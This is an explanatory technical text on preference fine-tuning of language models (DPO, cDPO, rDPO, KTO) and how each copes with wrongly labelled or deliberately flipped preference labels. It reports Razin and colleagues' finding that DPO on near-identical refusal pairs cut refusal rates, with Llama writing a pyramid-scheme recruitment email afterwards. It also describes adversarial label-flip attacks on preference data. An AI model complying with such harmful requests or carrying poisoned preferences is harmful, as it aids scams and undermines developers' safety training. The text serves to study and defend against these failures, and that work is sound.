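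The margin changes in proportion to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative, so it grows even when the chosen response loses probability. The chosen response loses probability when g⁺ · g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². This requires g⁻ to be larger than g⁺ and the two gradients to point in similar directions, as they tend to for similar responses. SFT on the chosen responses can contribute to this difference in size, because a response that already has high probability under the model has a small gradient.

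*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews another argument, which concludes that the fall is inevitable. The conclusion holds only if SFT has made the reference model imitate the chosen responses closely. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the implicit reward equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which can't be positive. Any model that differs from the reference model must therefore make the reference model's typical responses less probable on average. Close imitation makes the chosen responses typical, so their average log-probability has to fall. On some datasets, though, chosen responses do become more probable.

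Where the lost probability goes matters more than the drop itself. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports Ren and Sutherland's finding that it tends to concentrate on the token that is already most probable at each position. This is harmless if that token begins a sound refusal. It is more often a problem in mathematics, where few answers are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO reduced performance on math and reasoning. Safety training might seem less vulnerable to this problem because a refusal can take many acceptable forms.

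### When training on refusals reduces refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the fall in the chosen responses' log-probabilities, which they call likelihood displacement, can badly affect safety training. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with single-token answers. They first gave each model a pass of SFT on the preferred token, then ran DPO on one prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most in all eight runs they kept. But by step 25, almost all of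 the probability had moved to versions of "no" with a leading space. The effect also varied between models. In Gemma-2B, words like "yes" were among the top gains in only a few of ten runs.

The refusal experiment is closer to ordinary safety fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues used two models that already refused most harmful requests, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. They labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, not to keep them helpful.

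Both models refused less after DPO. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For example, when asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama originally wrote two refusals that differed by only a few words, but after training it wrote the email.

For more than 70% of the prompts, the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals. In such a pair, DPO lowers the probability of one refusal to separate it from the other, but because the two are so similar, the probability of both falls. Compliant responses can then become more likely. Razin and colleagues also trained the models only on pairs of refusals and, separately, only on pairs of non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases.

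### Filtering out similar pairs

Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. As a model processes a response, it produces an internal vector, called a hidden embedding, before each token. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The score has the same form as the gradient condition above, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen response's probability will fall. On UltraFeedback, a general dataset of AI-ranked responses, this probability fell more for groups of pairs with higher scores in every model tested. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other was a poor predictor of the fall. The raw score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so Razin and colleagues used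 a version that adjusts for length for the refusal data.

The experiment compared four versions of training. The first was ordinary DPO, and the second added an SFT loss on the chosen responses. The third used "gold" pairs, whose responses came from a variety of models and had human labels. The fourth used only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses.

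| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with SFT loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger increase than with the SFT loss |

The filtered data gave a better refusal rate than the SFT loss, although the chosen responses still became much less probable. The filtered pairs mostly contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, so the lost probability presumably went to other refusals. A drop in the likelihood of the chosen responses is therefore a poor measure of safety on its own.

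The filter discards most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of them also worked, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. The main comparison has no control trained on a random 5% of the pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from training on less data. The theory behind the score is also simplified, since it describes only the immediate effect of an update and assumes training can change each hidden embedding freely.

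Replacing DPO with IPO didn't stop the chosen responses' log-probabilities from falling. They fell by 73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama, and refusals dropped as well. IPO limits the margin between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, but both can still fall together, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) had already pointed out about IPO's loss.

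Better labels wouldn't have solved it either. When Razin and colleagues broke ties at random instead of with the reward model, the results were similar. A label that ranks one refusal above another may be accurate, in which case a method that corrects for flipped labels has nothing to correct. The two responses have to differ in the way the developer cares about.

If a dataset labels each response as safe or unsafe, as PKU-SafeRLHF does, a developer can use a cruder filter that needs no scores and keeps only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o write pairs of this kind, so their DPO baseline should have avoided the worst of the problem. Developers who sample both responses from their own model will get fewer such pairs as the model becomes safer, because both samples will more often be refusals. Those refusals can still serve as targets for SFT.

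Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO always has this effect, and they note that many developers have used it successfully. Their refusal experiment covers two fairly small models and one set of prompts. Some newer training recipes include an SFT loss by default. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, for instance, adding this loss largely suppressed the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses. When a paper reports a weak result for DPO on safety data, the cause may be the preference pairs or the lack of an SFT loss, and a reader needs to know about both before attributing the result to the comparison between responses itself.

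## How rDPO corrects for wrongly labelled pairs

DPO gives a reversed label the most weight once the model has learned the right order. Robust DPO (rDPO) changes the loss so that the effect of such labels cancels out on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived this loss in *Provably Robust DPO* for labels flipped at random at a single rate ε that the developer knows.

### What random flips do to DPO

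As before, m is the margin of a pair as labeled. Write ℓ(m) for its DPO loss, −log σ(m), and t for the true margin, which counts the better response as the chosen one. A correct label gives m = t and a flipped label gives m = −t. Because σ(t) is eᵗ times as large as σ(−t), the two possible losses differ by exactly the true margin:

ℓ(−t) = ℓ(t) + t

DPO pushes the two responses apart with a weight of σ(−m). A correct label therefore pushes toward the better response with weight σ(−t), and a flipped label pushes toward the worse one with weight σ(t). The average push toward the better response is

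(1 − ε) σ(−t) − ε σ(t) = σ(−t) − ε

Random flips thus reduce the average push by ε at every margin. When ε is 0.2, the push reaches zero at a margin of log 4, the limit derived earlier. At larger margins the push is negative, so training reduces the margin.

### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of DPO, proposed an earlier remedy in 2023 called conservative DPO (cDPO). It mixes the DPO loss with a copy in which the two responses have swapped places:

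L_cDPO = (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm

This is a form of label smoothing, a standard technique that treats each label as probably rather than certainly correct. Chowdhury and colleagues also derive cDPO from the probability of a noisy label. If the model predicts the true preference with probability σ(m), it predicts the recorded label with probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). The cDPO loss is an upper bound on the negative log of this probability, so lowering the loss lowers that bound.

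The cDPO loss is lowest where σ(m) = 1 − ε. When ε is 0.1, the best margin m is log 9, or about 2.2. A pair with a single label therefore has a finite best margin, as it does under IPO, whereas under DPO its margin would grow without limit. This makes cDPO useful against overconfidence.

cDPO does not undo the flips. Training cDPO on clean pairs is, on average, the same as training DPO on pairs with a share ε of the labels reversed. On data that already contains flips, cDPO adds the same noise again, raising the effective flip rate from ε to 2ε(1 − ε). If 20% of the labels are wrong, cDPO behaves on average like DPO with 32% wrong. The safe response still ranks first, but the best margin falls from 1.39 with plain DPO to 0.75.

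### The rDPO loss

Where cDPO adds the reversed copy, rDPO subtracts it and then rescales the result:

L_rDPO = [(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Its average over the flips equals the DPO loss on the correct label. A label is correct with probability 1 − ε, which makes m = t, and flipped with probability ε, which makes m = −t. Multiplied by 1 − 2ε, the average loss is

(1 − ε) [(1 − ε) ℓ(t) − ε ℓ(−t)] + ε [(1 − ε) ℓ(−t) − ε ℓ(t)]

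The two ℓ(−t) terms cancel. The ℓ(t) terms add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(t), and the bracket equals 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(t), the clean loss.

The shoplifting pair from earlier had a margin of 0.8 and a DPO loss of 0.371. With ε at 0.2, its rDPO loss is 0.104 if the label is correct and 1.438 if it is flipped. The average of these two losses, weighted 80% to the correct label and 20% to the flipped one, is 0.371, the same as the DPO loss.

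The result holds for any setting of the model's weights. With enough data, the average rDPO loss over noisy pairs therefore approaches the average DPO loss over clean pairs, so a developer can minimize the DPO loss over clean pairs without access to the clean labels. When ε is zero, rDPO is the same as DPO.

### Why rDPO pushes harder on flipped pairs too

Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the rDPO loss also has a shorter form:

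L_rDPO = ℓ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

The gradients of all three losses have the same form as DPO's, an update toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. They differ only in the weight on that update:

DPO: σ(−m)
cDPO: σ(−m) − ε
rDPO: σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

So rDPO adds the same constant to the weight of every pair, including those with flipped labels and those whose labels contradict what the model has learned. As Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, rDPO therefore moves the model in the wrong direction on a flipped pair more strongly than DPO or cDPO does.

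The correction still works on average because correct labels outnumber flipped ones. Its extra push, which has weight ε/(1 − 2ε), points the right way for a share 1 − ε of the labels and the wrong way for a share ε, leaving a net fraction of 1 − 2ε. Multiplying the weight by this fraction gives ε, which exactly offsets the average effect of the flips.

The table gives the weights for a pair with a true margin of 4 and a flip rate of 20%. The last row uses the negative log of the noisy-label probability, which the cDPO loss bounds from above.

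| Loss | Weight if the label is correct | Weight if the label is flipped | Average push toward the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.018 | 0.982 | −0.182 |
| cDPO | −0.182 | 0.782 | −0.302 |
| rDPO | 0.351 | 1.315 | +0.018 |
| Noisy-label likelihood | 0.013 | 0.050 | +0.001 |

Only rDPO reproduces the push of 0.018 that DPO would give on clean labels. But 0.018 is the difference between two much larger numbers, 0.8 × 0.351 and 0.2 × 1.315, so a small batch with one more flipped label than expected will move the model the wrong way.

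The variance of the loss measures the same problem. For a pair with true margin t, it follows from a formula in Chowdhury and colleagues' paper that the variance is

ε(1 − ε) t² / (1 − 2ε)²

For a pair with a margin of 4, random label flips give the rDPO loss a standard deviation of 1.5 when the flip rate ε is 0.1 and 9.8 when ε is 0.4. The DPO loss for the same pair, correctly labelled, is 0.018.

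Chowdhury and colleagues reject the noisy-label likelihood because its average differs from the clean loss. This difference matters less than it may seem. With unlimited data and a correct ε, both losses have their minimum in the same place, because the noisy-label likelihood accounts for the flips when it fits the recorded labels. It also gives almost no weight to a label that strongly contradicts the model. This slows learning, since a correct label that the model has not yet learned gets the same tiny weight.

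Neither rDPO nor its proof identifies which labels are wrong. In a survey of noise corrections, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) classes rDPO's guarantee as one about the trained policy, not about individual comparisons. The cancellation also has to happen across different pairs, because most pairs have only one label. A flipped label on one shoplifting prompt does little harm if correct labels on similar prompts pull the same weights the other way. If the model is large enough to memorize the flipped pair, nothing cancels the extra push.

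### The error bound and the price of noise

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained weights θ̂ can be from the best weights θ*. When the training data cover the model's features well, the distance is at most of the order of

1 / [γβ(1 − 2ε)] × √(d/n)

Here n is the number of pairs, d is the number of trainable weights, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins the model may produce. The distance shrinks as n increases and grows without bound as ε approaches 0.5.

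The result in this form needs several assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear. Each response has a fixed list of numerical features, and the log of its probability is a weighted sum of them, apart from a normalizing constant. This roughly describes a language model in which training changes only the last layer.
- The features and the weights are bounded.
- True preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and flips are random at a known rate.
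- The SFT model that produced the responses covers the feature space, so that no direction in which the weights could change is missing from the data.

Under the same assumptions, the bound on the weights implies a bound on how much less reward the trained policy earns than the best policy. Chowdhury and colleagues also state the theorem for neural networks, but that bound has a second term that does not vanish with more data. The theory therefore does not guarantee that rDPO finds the best policy for the models people fine-tune in practice.

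The dependence on ε has a simple consequence for data. To reach the same guaranteed error as DPO on clean labels, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs:

| Flip rate ε | Pairs needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times |

At a flip rate of 40%, 10,000 pairs are about as useful as 400 clean ones. These ratios compare two upper bounds, so the actual effect of the noise could differ. They also compare rDPO on noisy data with DPO on clean data, whereas a developer choosing a loss for a noisy dataset wants to know how the two methods compare on that dataset.

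A small slope γ can make the bound very loose. The logistic function's slope falls from 0.018 at a margin of 4 to 0.00005 at a margin of 10. The number of pairs the bound requires is proportional to 1/γ², so allowing margins up to 10 instead of 4 multiplies that number by about 150,000.

### A loss with no lower limit

Besides simplifying the proof, the assumption of bounded weights keeps the rDPO loss bounded below. The DPO loss never falls below zero, but the rDPO loss contains the term −εm/(1 − 2ε), which falls without limit as the margin m grows. With ε at 0.1, the rDPO loss is −1.25 at a margin of 10 and −12.5 at a margin of 100.

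rDPO's weight has the same problem. DPO's weight approaches zero as the model fits the label, but rDPO's never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 for a flip rate of 0.1 and 2 for a flip rate of 0.4. At a margin of 10, where the model has already learned the pair, rDPO's weight is about 2,750 times DPO's for a flip rate of 0.1.

Conflicting labels can hold the loss up, but only if there are enough of them. Suppose a model has to give the same margin to a group of similar pairs, and a share q of their labels favor the better response. The average rDPO loss is then lowest where

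σ(t) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

This formula corrects q, the observed share of labels that favor the better response, for flipped labels. If 80% of people prefer the better response and 10% of labels are flipped, q is 0.74, and the formula gives (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.8, which is the true share.

If everyone prefers the safe response, labels disagree only because some were flipped. At a flip rate of 10%, a group of 100 pairs might by chance contain 8 flipped labels instead of 10. The formula then gives (0.92 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.025. No margin can produce a probability above 1, so the average loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. If each pair has one label and the model can fit each pair separately, q is always 1 for the response labelled as preferred. The loss then keeps falling for every pair as the margin grows in the label's direction, so flipped labels push their margins the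 wrong way without limit.

In the theorem, the bounded weights limit the margin, so a minimum always exists, even if it lies at the edge of the permitted range. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit, so the margins stay finite only because training stops, as with DPO.

rDPO may also worsen likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen response's probability that Razin and colleagues found in DPO, because its push on each pair never fades. For a given pair, rDPO updates the model in the same direction as DPO, so the same pairs should be at risk.

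### When the flip rate is unknown

Developers don't know the true flip rate, ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is known in their theory but choose it by validation in practice. On Anthropic HH, 0.1 was the best of the four values they tried, measured by how often the implicit rewards ranked held-out pairs as labeled.

Those held-out labels can also contain flips. Random flips do little harm. If a model ranks a fraction *a* of the pairs correctly, it agrees with a fraction ε + (1 − 2ε)*a* of the noisy labels, so a better model still gets a better score on average. If the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, the comparison favors models that have learned those mistakes.

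Setting ε too low leaves part of the noise uncorrected, while setting it too high can leave the loss with no minimum, so training has no natural stopping point. Suppose everyone prefers the safe response and 10% of labels are flipped. A developer who assumes 5% gets a best margin of about 2.8, somewhat above DPO's 2.2. If the developer assumes 15%, the formula gives 1.07 and the loss has no minimum.

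The rate of disagreement between annotators is likely to be higher than ε because it includes honest disagreement about nearly tied responses. For example, if 85% of people prefer one response to another and a developer sets ε to 0.2 on clean labels, rDPO treats the minority's honest preferences as labelling errors and drives the margin between the two responses up without limit.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* objects more broadly that estimating the noise explicitly takes a lot of computation, and that a single estimate may miss the complexity of real errors.

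### Errors that are not random

Several sources of error are known to vary. *RE-PO* lists mistakes by annotators, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile feedback.

In the earlier example, the dataset has an overall flip rate of 10%, so a uniform correction sets ε to 0.1 for every pair. If annotators reverse 2% of the pairs about bomb recipes and 40% of those about profanity, that value is too high for the first group and too low for the second. For bomb recipes, the formula gives (0.98 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.1, which is above 1, so the margin grows without limit. For profanity, it gives (0.6 − 0.1)/0.8, or about 0.63, which is far from the correct value of 1 and only slightly better than the 0.6 that DPO would learn.

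The correction makes the result worse when most labels in a group are wrong, because subtracting the reversed copy strengthens the preference found in most of the labels. If annotators get 60% of the profanity pairs backwards, DPO learns a probability of 0.4 for the better response and rDPO learns 0.375.

A uniform correction can still help when error rates vary, as long as wrong labels stay in the minority. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), rDPO did better than DPO even when the flip probability differed from pair to pair.

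Other methods estimate the reliability of each label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss with a separate flip probability for every pair. A pair with a probability of 0.5 gets no weight, and above 0.5 the update reverses direction, which neither cDPO nor rDPO can do. But the developer then needs a model of who errs and when, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes that the method is consistent only if that model is correct. ROPO is more cautious. It can remove a pair's weight but never reverses its label.

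Deliberate attacks are even harder to correct for, because the attacker picks the labels that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels. For a log-linear policy, flipping a label shifts the gradient by an amount that does not depend on the current weights, because ℓ(−t) = ℓ(t) + t and t is linear in the weights. The paper uses this property to design trimmed losses and to bound the damage from any attack within the flip limit. Like rDPO's theoretical guarantees, the paper's guarantees cover log-linear policies but not full neural networks.

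### rDPO in the TRL library

To use rDPO in TRL, a user sets the DPO trainer's `loss_type` to `"robust"` and `label_smoothing` to the flip probability ε. Hugging Face gives 0.1 as a typical value, but the default is 0.0, which makes the rDPO loss identical to DPO's. A researcher who changes only the loss type is therefore still training with DPO. If a paper reports an rDPO baseline without giving ε, the baseline may have been plain DPO.

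The name `label_smoothing` can also mislead users, because label smoothing normally means mixing in the opposite label, as cDPO does, while the robust loss subtracts it. Earlier versions of the library offered both methods. One old version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gave cDPO its own loss type, `"cdpo"`. According to another, setting `label_smoothing` alone gave cDPO, and setting the robust loss type as well gave rDPO. An old script that set the smoothing value but not the loss type would have run cDPO.

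The documentation no longer mentions cDPO. It describes `label_smoothing` only for rDPO and for EXO, an unrelated loss for which the recommended value is 0.001. Anyone reproducing an older result needs to know the library version as well as the settings.

Two other features of the trainer are relevant to the missing lower limit. It makes three passes through the data by default, so a flipped pair can push the model the wrong way three times. It can also train on a weighted sum of several losses. This lets a developer combine the robust loss with an SFT loss on the chosen responses, but the SFT loss does not correct for flips.

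### Methods with similar names

Researchers have published several methods whose names or abbreviations are easy to mistake for rDPO.

| Name | Change to DPO | Uses a flip rate? |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Adds a reversed copy of the loss | Yes |
| rDPO | Subtracts a reversed copy and rescales | Yes |
| R-DPO | Adds a term for the difference in response length | No |
| Dr. DPO | Gives more weight to pairs whose labels fit the model | No |
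| RPO | Adds an SFT loss | No |

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) confuses rDPO with cDPO: it attributes rDPO to Chowdhury and colleagues but prints the cDPO formula, with a plus sign and no division by 1 − 2ε. A baseline built from that formula would correct in the opposite direction from rDPO. The paper also compares ε to a smoothing factor.

R-DPO, with a hyphen, usually means length-regularized DPO, which counters DPO's tendency to favor longer responses and does not correct for wrong labels. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists LD-DPO, which addresses the same length bias by reducing the influence of the extra tokens in the longer response, and Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), which combines DPO and SFT.

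Dr. DPO, short for Distributionally Robustifying DPO, does address wrong labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* defines its loss as

L_Dr.DPO = −β′ log E[σ(m)^(1/β′)]

where E is the average over pairs and β′ is a setting separate from β. The gradient multiplies each pair's DPO weight by σ(m)^(1/β′), relative to the average of that factor over the data. With β′ at 1, the factor is 0.98 for a margin of 4 and 0.02 for a margin of −4. A smaller β′ discounts contradictory labels more heavily, and a very large one brings back ordinary DPO.

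The paper describes this as optimizing against worst-case pairs, but the formula gives more weight to pairs the model already fits. When a label contradicts the model, Dr. DPO therefore lowers the pair's weight, while rDPO raises it. Dr. DPO needs no flip rate and can reduce the effect of an individual mistake. But, like DPO's own weight, it cannot distinguish a mistake from a correct label the model has not learned yet.

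The term "distributionally robust" also covers more than one loss. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) uses it for a different loss, which it derives and shows to be equivalent to DPO plus a penalty on confident predictions when the preference is ambiguous. That penalty limits margins, as cDPO does, whereas rDPO's correction increases them.

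## How KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad

DPO and rDPO use the margin between two responses to the same prompt. KTO has one response and a binary label, so it needs something else to compare the response with. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the idea for this comparison from prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992. Wrong labels also affect KTO's loss quite differently from DPO's.

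### Gains and losses in prospect theory

Suppose a gamble pays $100 with a probability of 80% and costs $100 otherwise. Its expected value is $60, but most people would accept far less to give it up, as Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, point out. Prospect theory explains this with a value function, which converts an outcome z into its subjective value relative to a reference point z0:

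v(z) = (z − z0)^α if z ≥ z0

v(z) = −λ(z0 − z)^α if z < z0

In experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman found median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. Because α is below 1, changes matter less the further they are from the reference point, so the first $100 matters more than the step from $1,000 to $1,100. Because λ is above 1, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. With z0 at zero, winning $100 has a value of about 58 and losing $100 a value of about −129. The gamble's average value is then about 20, the same as the value of a guaranteed $30.

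The full theory also has a weighting function, since people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events. KTO leaves it out.

### The KTO loss

In KTO, the outcome is the implicit reward of a response, written r_θ(x, y). Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the powers in the value function with the logistic function because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The logistic curve is also steepest at the reference point and flatter on both sides, but it levels off completely, whereas the original keeps rising. Let

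u = β(r_θ(x, y) − z0)

The value of a response is λ_D σ(u) if its label is "desirable" and λ_U σ(−u) if its label is "undesirable". The loss is λ_D or λ_U minus this value, which gives

ℓ = λ_D (1 − σ(u)) for a desirable response

ℓ = λ_U σ(u) for an undesirable response

Training lowers the average loss over all the records. A larger β makes the curve level off sooner and in practice limits drift from the reference model, much as it does in DPO.

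In the earlier shoplifting example, the refusal had an implicit reward of +3 and the tips had −5. If β is 0.1, z0 is 1 and both weights are 1, then u is 0.2 for the refusal and −0.6 for the tips, and the losses are 0.45 and 0.35. Both losses were 0.5 before training. Neither calculation uses the other response, so the two records could come from different prompts.

### A reference point in place of the second response

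DPO uses the implicit reward of the rejected response as the reference point for the chosen one. KTO instead uses z0, the average implicit reward of the responses the policy model might write for the same prompt. This average is the KL divergence between the policy model and the reference model.

This choice also removes the term that forced DPO to use pairs. For the best model under the RLHF objective, β times the implicit reward equals r(x, y) − β log Z(x), where r(x, y) is the true reward. Averaging over that model's own responses gives βz0 = E[r(x, y′)] − β log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other leaves

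u = r(x, y) − E[r(x, y′)]

The Z(x) terms cancel, and u measures how far the response's reward is above or below the model's average reward for that prompt. In the earlier two-response example, the refusal had a reward of 1, the tips had a reward of 0, and the best model with β at 0.5 refused 76% of the time. Its average reward is 0.76, so u is 0.24 for the refusal and −0.76 for the tips.

The exact z0 would require new responses from the policy model at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the microbatch, the small group of records that the computer processes together. They shift the responses by one place, so that each prompt gets the response to another prompt, and average the implicit rewards of these mismatched combinations. If the average is negative, they use zero:

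ẑ0 = max(0, average of log [π_θ(y_j | x_i) / π_ref(y_j | x_i)]), where y_j is the response to the next prompt after x_i

All the records in the microbatch share this one number. Training treats it as a constant, so no gradient flows through it.

The estimate is biased for several reasons. The KL divergence averages over responses that the policy model generates for a prompt, but the estimate uses dataset responses to other prompts. Replacing negative averages with zero raises the estimate, although it also reduces the variance. And because prompts share the estimate, it can't cancel a Z(x) that differs from prompt to prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't pair each prompt with its own response because annotators often labelled those responses very good or very bad, which makes their rewards unrepresentative. They add that a person's reference point would be biased too, since people give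 too much weight to responses they have recently judged, but this doesn't show that the two biases are alike.

Safety data may make the estimate even less reliable. A stock refusal fits almost any harmful prompt, so pairing it with another such prompt doesn't produce a real mismatch. If a microbatch contains many of these refusals, z0 may rise along with their implicit rewards, and a higher z0 lowers u for every response in the batch.

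When SFT on the same desirable responses comes first, the estimate quickly approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say a developer can set it to zero. They consider the estimate necessary if there was no SFT or the SFT data came from elsewhere.

### Weighting good and bad responses

The weights λ_D and λ_U replace the single λ of prospect theory. Both are 1 by default. If the dataset has n_D desirable and n_U undesirable responses, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

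1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 3/2

For example, with one desirable response for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. The range comes from experiments rather than theory. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on unbalanced samples from a mixture that included Anthropic HH, and 1:1 on UltraFeedback.

The recommendation gives desirable responses at least as much total weight as undesirable ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect this works because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxicity, where avoiding the worst outcomes matters more, they suggest that the reverse may work better:

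λ_D n_D < λ_U n_U

With 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe responses, a developer could give the unsafe ones more total weight by keeping λ_D at 1 and raising λ_U to 1.5. The KTO paper's suggestion to use such weighting against toxicity is plausible for safety fine-tuning, but the paper includes no toxicity experiment to support it. Lowering the probability of an unsafe response also doesn't determine which response gains the lost probability, a problem Razin and colleagues found with DPO. Splitting preference pairs produces equal numbers of good and bad responses, so a KTO baseline trained on split pairs with the default weights weights both groups equally overall and doesn't follow the toxicity advice.

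### Which responses KTO ignores

The gradient of the loss on one response is

−λ_D β σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) ∇log π_θ(y | x) if desirable

+λ_U β σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) ∇log π_θ(y | x) if undesirable

Gradient descent therefore makes desirable responses more probable and undesirable ones less probable. *AMaPO* (2025), which compares the gradients of several preference losses, also gives the product σ(1 − σ) for both labels. The product is largest when u is zero and shrinks as u moves away from zero. The table compares it with DPO's weight, σ(−m). A positive number in the first column means the model already fits the label, so for an undesirable response the number is −u.

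| u (KTO) or m (DPO) | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The two methods treat well-learned examples alike but differ sharply on labels that contradict the model. Suppose training has lowered the implicit reward of a response containing shoplifting tips to 40 below z0, and one record wrongly labels that response desirable. With β at 0.1, u is −4 and the record has a weight of only 0.018.

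Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a record's contribution to the gradient tends to zero as its reward moves infinitely far above or below z0, provided that the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. They argue that this helps KTO avoid fitting noise. They acknowledge that the contribution of a correctly labelled response that is hard to learn also shrinks, so KTO may underfit complicated preferences.

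This protection is absent at the start of training, when u is zero for every response and every record has a weight of 0.25. A wrong label counts as much as a right one until other records have moved the model away from it. If the model memorizes the wrong label first, u grows in the wrong direction and the weight shrinks too, which leaves the mistake in place.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to remedy underfitting. For a desirable response whose reward is 40 below z0, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.05 changes u from −4 to −2. The product σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) rises from 0.018 to 0.105. Even after this product is multiplied by the smaller β, the response has about three times as much influence as before. This increase applies both to mislabelled responses and to correctly labelled ones that the model needs to learn from.

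*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) favors Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), an alternative to KTO that uses a logarithmic loss and keeps a useful gradient across samples. For a desirable response, this loss weights the gradient by σ(−u), so the model learns faster from a hard example with a correct label, but a wrong label also gets nearly full weight.

The smaller weights also affect which learning rate suits KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that the best rate is usually two to ten times DPO's. For models with 8 billion parameters, they recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with a DPO default of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A comparison that runs both methods at DPO's learning rate may therefore undertrain KTO.

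### Why random flips can leave the best model unchanged

KTO has another source of robustness, which doesn't depend on ignoring individual records. Set both weights to 1. A response has a loss of 1 − σ(u) if its label is desirable and σ(u) if its label is undesirable, and the two add up to 1 whatever u is. Reversing a label therefore turns a loss of ℓ into 1 − ℓ. If every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, the average loss is

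(1 − ε)ℓ + ε(1 − ℓ) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ + ε

For any flip rate below 50%, this is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Neither the multiplier nor the constant moves the minimum, so with enough data the best model is the same as it would be with clean labels. Unlike rDPO, KTO gets this result without knowing ε. However, flipped labels weaken the training signal. A flip rate of 20% leaves 60% of the average gradient, and a rate of 40% leaves 20%.

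The statement about the minimum assumes that z0 is fixed. In training, z0 changes with the model, but the usual estimate of it doesn't use the labels. So for any given model weights, random flips shrink the average gradient without changing its direction.

A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels add up to a constant. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, summarize earlier work on classifiers showing that symmetry is sufficient for robustness to random label flips. The sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(z), is symmetric, but the logistic loss, which DPO uses, is not.

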